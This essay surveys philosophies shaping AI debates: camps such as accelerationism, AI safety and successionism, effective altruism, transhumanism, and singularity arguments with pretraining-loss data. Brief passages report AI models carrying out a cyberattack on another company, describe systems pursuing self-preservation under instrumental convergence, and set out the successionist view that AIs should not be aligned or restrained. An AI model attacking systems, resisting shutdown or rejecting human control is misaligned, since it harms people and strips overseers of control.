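# Philosophies around artificial intelligence and their influence on debates about its future

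## The main camps and the terms of the debate

Several schools of thought about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over what the technology will become and what people should do about it. In September 2026 the United States government targeted one of them, effective altruism. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, had called for slower AI development. President Donald Trump replied that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes effective altruism as a movement that uses data to work out how time and money can do the most good. The movement grew quickly in the 2010s, with causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Understanding how it came to stand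 for fear of AI requires some vocabulary.

### Terms

A large language model is an AI system that learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. It can converse and write code, and with access to other software it can act as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI brought such models to a wide public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the philosophy in these debates predates such models. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) still recommends Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to newcomers, but warns them that it was written before the current kind of AI.

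Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, but there is no agreed definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. A system that could do nearly any office job but made no discoveries would be AGI in the usual sense but not in Field's. Field's definition is closer to superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. People who give different dates for AGI may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

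Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Developers train a modern system until it behaves well on the cases they test, rather than writing those aims into it line by line. A system can behave well on those cases for reasons that do not hold in others. Alignment in this sense also does not guarantee that a system does good, since one that faithfully helps a tyrant is aligned.

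An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition is harder to apply. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies and who expected humanity to end up permanently ruled by a (hopefully benevolent) AI. He thought this much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. The future he expected could still count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Researchers use the half-joking term "P(doom)" for the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Field reports an estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

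Expected value is used to compare choices with uncertain outcomes. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a donor can pay for a clinic that will certainly save 100 lives, or for a project with one chance in a thousand of preventing a pandemic that would kill a million people. The project's expected value is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives, ten times that of the clinic. But if the true chance is one in a hundred thousand, the project's expected value falls to 10 lives, and the clinic is much the better choice. Nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe from past cases, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about what probability to assign.

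Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. It is distinct from expected value reasoning, though people often confuse the two. A government that weighs the odds of a flood against the price of a dam is calculating expected value, but it need not accept utilitarianism, which adds the claim that what counts is wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If a machine could have wellbeing, a consistent utilitarian would have to count that too.

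### The camps

Accelerationists expect AI to bring great benefits and want them soon. Häggström, who counts the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and LeCun among them, says they see excessive safety concern and overregulation as the main threat to human flourishing. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), accelerationism originally held that the way out of the problems of capitalism and technology was to intensify both. The Silicon Valley version, effective accelerationism, promotes fast and unconstrained development as the solution to global problems. The paper is hostile to this version, and objects more to its faith in markets to steer technology than to its faith in technology itself.

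The people who fear catastrophe call their research field AI safety. They want caution but differ widely on how much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long concerned with AI risk, wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Amodei asks for a slower pace from inside a company that builds some of the most capable systems.

Successionists would accept AI as humanity's successor. They think AIs could become morally better than people, in which case it would be wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on how to create a "Worthy Successor", where one speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, objected that AI should stay a tool for human flourishing.

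A fourth camp rejects the other three framings because they all make the arrival of superhuman AI the main question. Its members study existing harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and many work in AI ethics. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), one of its best-known organisations, wants communities to help shape the technologies that affect them, and considers refusing to build a technology a legitimate choice. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacks the tech "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep everyone safe from it.

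*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the debate differently, into three camps that leave out successionists. It compares a text by MIRI, a manifesto by Andreessen and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy, and finds that each presents the future as more or less fixed unless the world adopts the remedy it proposes. One text per camp is thin evidence for how whole camps think, but the observation fits these texts well.

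The alliances also shift. Häggström points out that people have proposed every possible grouping of two camps against one. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI posed no existential risk, against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark of the safety camp. Häggström, who acknowledges leaning toward the safety side, would rather see ethics and safety united against the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety and acceleration together as branches of one family of ideas that critics call TESCREAL. The cause of the split between ethics and safety is also disputed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts money and competition among the causes, but calls it simplistic to attribute the split to them alone.

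### One philosophy, opposite policies

The camps do not correspond to separate philosophies, because people with the same moral theory can join different camps if their beliefs about AI differ. A utilitarian who expects AI to cure major diseases within a few years, and trusts its makers to control it, should want faster development because people will die with every year of delay. If she instead believes that the same AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, she should want it stopped. If she also thinks that machines could enjoy far more wellbeing than people ever will, she has a reason to welcome them as successors.

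Effective altruism shows the same spread in practice. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that many of its adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed both that AI could advance humanity and that it could do great harm. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls it a mainstream view within the movement that humanity should eventually hand control to a very powerful AI. Williams is a critic, and Amodei has rejected the idea for himself and for Anthropic. Still, effective altruists have been sympathetic both to this idea and to MIRI's off switch, a very different position.

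Transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to surpass their biological limits, splits in a similar way. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many who look forward to a posthuman future reject replacement by AI because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres opposes both groups, and therefore thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people would be content to see the biological species replaced, whether by AI or by posthumans.

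*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some evidence on where the disagreement lies. It used several language models to break down the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a technology interview show, into their premises. The models sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

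The study separates root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were settled. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements on average, and forecasts 25.7%. Values made up 11.1%, less than their 16.6% share of the premises in those arguments. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

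One worry is that people leave their values unspoken. Speakers left 42.5% of value premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, reached the same result. That is a fair answer for these speakers, but it does not extend to the debate over successionism, which is clearly about values because one side denies that the end of humanity would be a loss.

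Field's survey shows a similar picture among working researchers. Of the 1,090 people who received it, 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Respondents in the "tool" cluster tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called those risks generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the camps are less distinct among researchers than in public debate.

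The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Some 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but worry may instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single safety fellowship.

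### Four kinds of influence

If forecasts and causal claims divide people more than values do, a philosophy may shape the debate mainly by making some story about the future seem plausible. This is influence through premises, in which the philosophy supplies part of the argument behind someone's decision. One can test for it by removing the premise and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Häggström does this with his own side's argument. He still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety, which rests on the enormous number of people who may live in the future, but he has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public because he thinks the danger that AI might kill people now alive is reason enough. Anyone who agrees with him can support AI safety without being a longtermist.

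A philosophical movement can also supply a company's staff and funders. Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and adds that neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Although such ties are easy to document, their influence is hard to judge because an employee who holds a philosophy may still do what any other employee would have done.

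Funding is better documented. Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The grant is good evidence of what the donor hoped for but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI went on to do, and a donor's intentions can lose influence once a company has larger sources of income.

Vocabulary is the part of these philosophies that has spread furthest, but it is the weakest evidence of their influence. People who have never read the arguments behind "alignment", "existential risk" and "P(doom)" now use the terms, and even in Field's sample of experts, a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Terms still affect what people pay attention to, and opponents coin them too. Field complains that "doomer" and "accelerationist" have become insults, and the Defense Department's slogan relies on using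 the name of a movement to stand for a whole set of worries about AI.

Studies of how philosophies influence AI policy often show only that the two are similar. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the assumptions of their three camps in the laws and strategies of several countries, but they admit that they cannot tell whether the ideas reached policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. A policy can also resemble a philosophy without being influenced by it, because both respond to the same facts.

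### Three rival explanations

Anyone who claims that a philosophy caused an outcome has to show that it explains more than simpler causes do, namely commercial interest, rivalry between states, and what the technology has been shown to do. All three were present in the dispute of September 2026. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that stocks slipped at the prospect of a slower build-out of AI. Jensen Huang, who described the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. His commercial position could have led him to that opinion without any influence from accelerationist philosophy.

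Commercial interest is a weaker explanation of why some companies asked for restraint. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. A cynical answer is that costly rules can protect large firms from smaller competitors. That could explain a call for licences or compulsory tests, but it is harder to explain a call for everyone to slow down, including the leaders. Even then, a company that feared being overtaken might gain from a slowdown.

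Rivalry between states can lead a government to speed up AI development with no philosophy behind the policy. Trump said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one of his 2025 executive orders as a turn towards accelerationism, and also remark that it suits corporate lobbyists and nationalists. Accelerationists, lobbyists and nationalists would all have written much the same order, so one cannot tell from its text whose ideas shaped it. Settling the question would require evidence of who drafted the order, what they had read and what they struck out.

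The strongest rival explanation for concern about AI is the technology itself, and each incident strengthens that explanation. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build its own next generation, and a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another AI company, Hugging Face. An engineer or a member of the public who had never heard of effective altruism could find both alarming. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

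Even so, people read the same events in opposite ways. Amodei took the attack as a warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, while Trump kept calling such fears a hoax. Prior beliefs matter here, and a philosophy is one source of them. Timing also helps separate the influence of philosophy from that of events. By September 2026, the systems' behaviour gave people reason enough to worry. But when Open Philanthropy reportedly made its grant in 2017, ChatGPT was still five years away and there had been no such attack, so an argument about the future is a much more likely explanation for that decision.

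## Transhumanism: changing human nature by technology

Transhumanism aims to surpass biological limits through technology. It is decades older than the companies now building AI, and some of the ideas in today's debate come from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its leading advocates, introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) calls human nature "a half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould. He hopes that they will eventually become posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now.

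### From Huxley to the Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the name in *Transhumanism* (1957). He compared humanity to someone who has suddenly become managing director of "the business of evolution" and cannot refuse the job. He thought the whole species could transcend the "wretched makeshift" that human life had been so far. His methods were mostly social: better education, more beautiful towns, limits on population growth and techniques of spiritual development. He did not mention implants, genetic engineering or thinking machines.

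Other writers had been discussing such technologies since the 1920s, when the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Max More, a British immigrant to California who had changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving, helped bring together the scattered enthusiasts for these ideas. He and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and stands for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) sets out seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. According to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, this was the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism,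 although it defines only one form.

Extropianism adds an ethic of constant self-improvement and, at first, a libertarian politics. A 1990s version of *The Extropian Principles* included "spontaneous order", meaning decentralised, voluntary social coordination. Max More later replaced this with "open society", which rules out authoritarian control but allows many kinds of institution.

Other transhumanists wanted a larger role for the state. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) describes how he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998 for transhumanists of every political view. The sociologist James Hughes, who became its secretary, argues for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments check that enhancements are safe and make them available to everyone.

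### Posthumanism and cosmism

Academic posthumanism differs from transhumanism, despite the similar name. Scholars in the humanities use the term for a criticism of the idea that humans are separate from and superior to animals, machines and the rest of nature. They often draw on Donna Haraway, who would "rather be a cyborg than a goddess". Bostrom notes that she rejects the habit of associating men with culture and technology and women with nature. Someone could accept all of this without wanting a longer life or a better memory, because it concerns how people think about humanity.

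Modern cosmism is close to transhumanism but broader. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) defines it as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence and a former chairman of Humanity+, avoided the word "transhumanism" because it keeps the focus on humanity. He took the word "cosmism" from the Russian Cosmists of around 1900, among them Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

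Cosmism also adds the metaphysical claims that everything that exists has some form of awareness, and that the universe as a whole quite likely does too (Goertzel, 2010, *Some Cosmist Principles*). Transhumanists need not believe any of this, and it fits poorly with More's principles, in which he prefers "science to mysticism". But some transhumanists are religious. Cannon (2010), a Mormon transhumanist, compares cosmism with his own views in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*.

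### The argument for enhancement

The case for enhancement has three premises. Health, long life and mental ability are good for the people who have them. The amount of these goods that humans have now has no special standing, so if more would be better, there is reason to seek more. And people have the right to decide what to do with their own bodies and minds. If these premises are true, people should be free to use safe enhancements, and society has reason to develop them.

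Some traits help only people who have more of them than others do. If everyone grew four inches taller, nobody would gain an advantage. The bioethicist Søren Holm has applied the point to intelligence, asking what status Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. Bostrom accepts the point for height and would not promote enhancements that give only a relative advantage. But a stronger immune system helps a person no matter how many others have one, and it also protects the people around them. Intelligence probably brings both kinds of benefit, since a cleverer population would compete just as hard for places at Oxford but might also cure more diseases.

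Bostrom holds that other people's disgust at a choice does not normally justify coercion, although he allows restrictions when one person's decision substantially affects others. He cites the eugenics movement as a reason to distrust collective plans to improve people. Some critics charge that transhumanism descends from eugenics. The right to choose also gives little guidance about children, since parents who select an embryo are deciding for someone who cannot consent. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents should select the child who can expect the best life, and that others may persuade them but not force them.

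The argument depends mostly on the claim that the present human level has no special standing. Bostrom supports this claim by comparing humans with chimpanzees, who cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. Humans may be just as unable to imagine the most valuable kinds of posthuman life. This possibility is a reason to explore, but it is weak evidence that there is anything worth finding.

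### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord offer a better argument, in *The Reversal Test* (2006), against people who expect enhancement to turn out badly. They imagine a safe and affordable treatment that raises intelligence. An opponent thinks the consequences would be bad overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord then ask her whether a treatment that safely lowers intelligence would also be bad. She almost certainly thinks it would.

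She is now committed to the view that present intelligence is at a local optimum, a level where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Only a few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were at one, and she needs to explain why it is. If she can't, her opinion probably comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

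Status quo bias is well documented. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable option.

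The opponent might answer that evolution has already produced the best level of intelligence. This argument works for the size of the heart relative to the body, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that it works for the mind. A large brain uses a lot of energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and a large head made birth more dangerous before modern obstetrics. Evolution also favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make anyone's life go well.

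She could object instead that change is expensive. The United States keeps its old units of measurement for this reason, though few people doubt that the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord reply that new school curricula would be a one-off cost, while the benefits of higher intelligence would be permanent. If she points to unknown dangers, they answer that there may also be unknown benefits, and that a more intelligent population might be better at handling other dangers, such as pandemics. She might also say that morality requires us only to benefit people who will exist anyway, not to create better-off people. But people who will exist anyway would benefit too, from their own enhancement or from the discoveries of a more capable younger generation.

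Because judgements about drawbacks and risks may be biased too, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. They imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will cause unavoidable mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to stop this. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poison, so anyone who welcomes it should also welcome enhancement in ordinary circumstances.

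The test shifts the burden of proof fairly, but it has limits. It concerns only consequences, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that enhancement is wrong in itself. It also does not favour every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, since clothes and buildings fit the present range of heights. More important for transhumanism, they concede in a footnote that the verdict becomes less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test therefore supports a modest rise in intelligence much better than it supports becoming posthuman.

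### Equality and human nature

In *Transhumanism* (2004), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama nominated the movement as the world's most dangerous idea. He argues that equal rights rest on the belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. He asks what rights enhanced people would claim against those they left behind, and whether others would have any real choice but to follow them. He expects enhancement to be out of reach for people in the poorest countries.

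Bostrom (2004), in a reply also titled *Transhumanism*, says this argument makes three assumptions: that there is a human essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubts that biology supports the idea of an essence but focuses on the other two assumptions. He argues that a conscious and morally responsible visitor from space would have moral standing without being human, and that if "essence" means only the capacity for moral agency, a better memory or a longer life would not destroy it. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, accordingly argues for a concept of dignity that includes posthumans.

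Bostrom is right about what enhanced people would deserve, but Fukuyama also worries about how people would behave. It is encouraging that the law already treats people of very different abilities as equals, but those differences do not divide society into two groups. Equal treatment would be harder to maintain if there were a large, inherited gap between rich and poor families. Bostrom wants wide access to enhancements for this reason. Wide access would deal with the price, but it would increase the pressure on anyone who wanted to refuse, such as a worker whose colleagues had all had a memory treatment.

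Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to inequality. If it would be bad for the rich to become cleverer because inequality would grow, it should be good for them to suffer slight brain damage, but few people would say it is. They admit that this argument works only for people who are already privileged. If someone of average welfare became more or less intelligent, society would become less equal, so their present level is the best one for equality.

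Fukuyama also thinks that good and bad traits are connected. People who never felt jealousy would never feel love, he says, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. A reply in the magazine Reason points out that antidepressants do not make anyone less human. That answers the claim about essence well, but not the claim that traits are connected. Whether a good trait depends on a bad one is a question for biology, and the answer may differ between traits.

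### Giftedness

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) concedes at the start that some of the usual objections to enhancement fail. He points out that designing a child does not take away its freedom to choose its own genes, because no child has that freedom. He adds that enhancement in sport is not unfair in itself, since some athletes are already born with better genes than others.

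Sandel objects to "hyperagency", a drive to master nature, including human nature, because it leaves no room for seeing talents as gifts that are not wholly our own doing. He argues that parents should have what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden", a willingness to love children whose qualities they did not choose. He also gives a secular reason, which is that people who regard their talents as achievements may lose some of their humility and their solidarity with others. He still supports medicine, because healing allows a child's natural capacities to flourish.

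The reversal test has little force here. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel's view may pass it, because he seems to think that parents already control their children too much and should do so less. But his position depends heavily on the distinction between healing and enhancing, which is hard to draw. Bostrom counts vaccination as an enhancement of the immune system, whereas Sandel's principle allows it as the prevention of disease. Ageing is a bigger problem for Sandel because it causes much of the illness that medicine tries to treat. If slowing it counts as healing, he has no objection to one of transhumanism's main goals. His argument is strongest when parents choose their children's talents.

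### Merging with machines

Some transhumanists see AI partly as a means to these ends, since a machine more intelligent than people might discover how to stop ageing. Others expect people to merge with AI. Max More looks forward to "a posthuman synthesis" in which people integrate intelligent technology into themselves. The first of the "Ten Cosmist Convictions", which Goertzel wrote with Giulio Prisco, is that humans will merge with technology.

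Transhumanism covers several technologies. The mildest connects a living brain more closely to a computer. The scientist J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants in 1929, and Bostrom imagines radio transmitters connected to the brain that would give people a kind of telepathy. The most radical is mind uploading, which Bostrom describes in three steps. First, a machine scans a brain in fine detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under powerful microscopes. A computer then uses the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and adds models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure, and the mind continues as software in a robot body or a virtual world.

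Even if uploading worked, it is unclear whether the original person would survive, and transhumanists disagree about it. If the scan left the brain unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and the one in the old body would still grow old and die. It is hard to see how destroying the brain during the scan would help that person. Bostrom compares the general problem with Christian doubts about whether a purified soul in heaven would still be the same person. He thinks adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them and that gradual change is safer, which favours implants over uploading.

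If machines are going to surpass people, merging with them is appealing because someone who shared their abilities would not be left behind. Goertzel expects technology to let minds expand far beyond the limits of the human brain. But the human part of the merged system would not necessarily stay in charge. If the machine thought thousands of times faster and better than the brain attached to it, the brain might contribute almost nothing to the system's decisions.

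Merging also differs from replacement. Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar people, and says that morality requires strong resistance to this. For the same reason, he wants existing people to have the chance to become posthuman rather than be replaced by a new population. Three bioethicists had proposed making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity, arguing that posthumans might enslave or slaughter ordinary people. Bostrom thinks better health or memory is unlikely to lead to this. But he says that building a superintelligent machine capable of destroying humanity could be such a crime if it were done without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features.

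Transhumanism gives reasons both for hurrying and for waiting. In 2003 Bostrom cited the 150,000 deaths that occur each day, about 55 million a year, as a reason to develop enhancement technologies as quickly as possible. He also called global security "nonnegotiable", because extinction would end the project. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, and waiting a year would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the 55 million lost during that year, so it would be worth it. If the delay lowered the risk by only half a point, it would save 40 million, and going ahead would be better.

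## The singularity and the rationalist case for catastrophe

The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Some transhumanists look forward to it as the moment when people will merge with machines and stop dying. Other people, many of them former enthusiasts, expect it to kill everyone. Both groups start from the idea of an intelligence explosion.

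### From Good to Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

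The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He argued that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do, and said he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described a more hopeful singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, in which people would merge with their machines. Singularitarianism is the belief that such an event is coming and that people should work to make it go well.

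Kurzweil's trend differs from Good's explosion. Something that doubles every two years grows exponentially, but in an explosion each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its clearest form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human and "AI++" for AI that exceeds the best human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

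1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes from his three premises that there will be AI++, provided nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion that takes a few weeks.

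The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers defends it by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The process continues if a machine that is 10% more intelligent can build a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, but the gains soon become negligible if they shrink to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on.

### A numerical example

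Suppose that an AI system takes a year to double its own ability, and that a system with twice the ability does research twice as fast. If the second doubling is no harder than the first, it takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ..., never passes 24 months. In general, if the first doubling takes time *t* and each one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, the whole series takes *t*/(1 − *r*). Even with *r* at 0.9, a series that starts with a one-year doubling would end within ten years. Mathematically, the system doubles infinitely many times in that period. In reality physical limits would stop it, but it might already be far beyond human ability by then.

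Now suppose each doubling takes more research than the last, because the easy improvements come first. The system still gets faster, but it has more research to do before each new doubling.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of each round, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Half | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | Three quarters | 3.8 years |
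| Twice as much | The same | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | One and a half times | 113 years |

In every row, ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. The rate at which research gets harder determines whether that takes two years or more than a century. A rate below two produces an explosion, a rate of two produces ordinary exponential growth, and a rate above two means progress slows down even though the machine keeps improving itself.

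Ever-shorter rounds of improvement are not enough either. If the first round takes a year and each round takes half as long as the last but also brings half the percentage gain (100%, then 50%, then 25%), the system completes infinitely many rounds within two years but never reaches five times its original ability.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that defenders of the intelligence explosion assume the favourable rows of such a table without enough evidence. His best objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring researchers, and economists have calculated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

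He also points to bottlenecks. If writing code takes up half the time in a research project and a machine makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long. Hardware also has physical limits, since a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, improved at a roughly steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

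None of this shows that AI will stop improving, and Thorstad does not say it will. A defender can reply that the history of chips concerns human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. This is a fair reply to the point about ideas, but it makes the bottlenecks matter more, because the copies would compete for the same computers to run their experiments.

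### The record of 2026

OpenAI has published figures that allow a partial test. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its "loss", or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this number is key to understanding AI progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right next word or word fragment rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

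Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This appears to count against Thorstad, because the curve should have flattened if ideas were running out.

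But the faster progress in 2026 may reflect a backlog of delayed improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the web forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The figures fit this explanation. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If 2026 released a backlog, the fair comparison is with the average over the whole period. About three and a quarter years at the slow rate and nine months at the fast one lower the loss by 0.19 in total, or 0.047 a year, which is about twice the slow rate rather than seven times.

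The measurement has its own problems. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI tested its models on its own code, when recent models may have had more training on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some reassurance about the code. He measured 19 models that anyone can download and found that their scores on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

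A bigger difficulty is that loss covers only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. Their capability scores, however, were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov estimates that models with the same loss still improve at about 52% of the overall rate for the best downloadable models (range 35% to 75%).

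Broad measures of capability would therefore be a better place to look for an explosion, and they do not show the same sudden break. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

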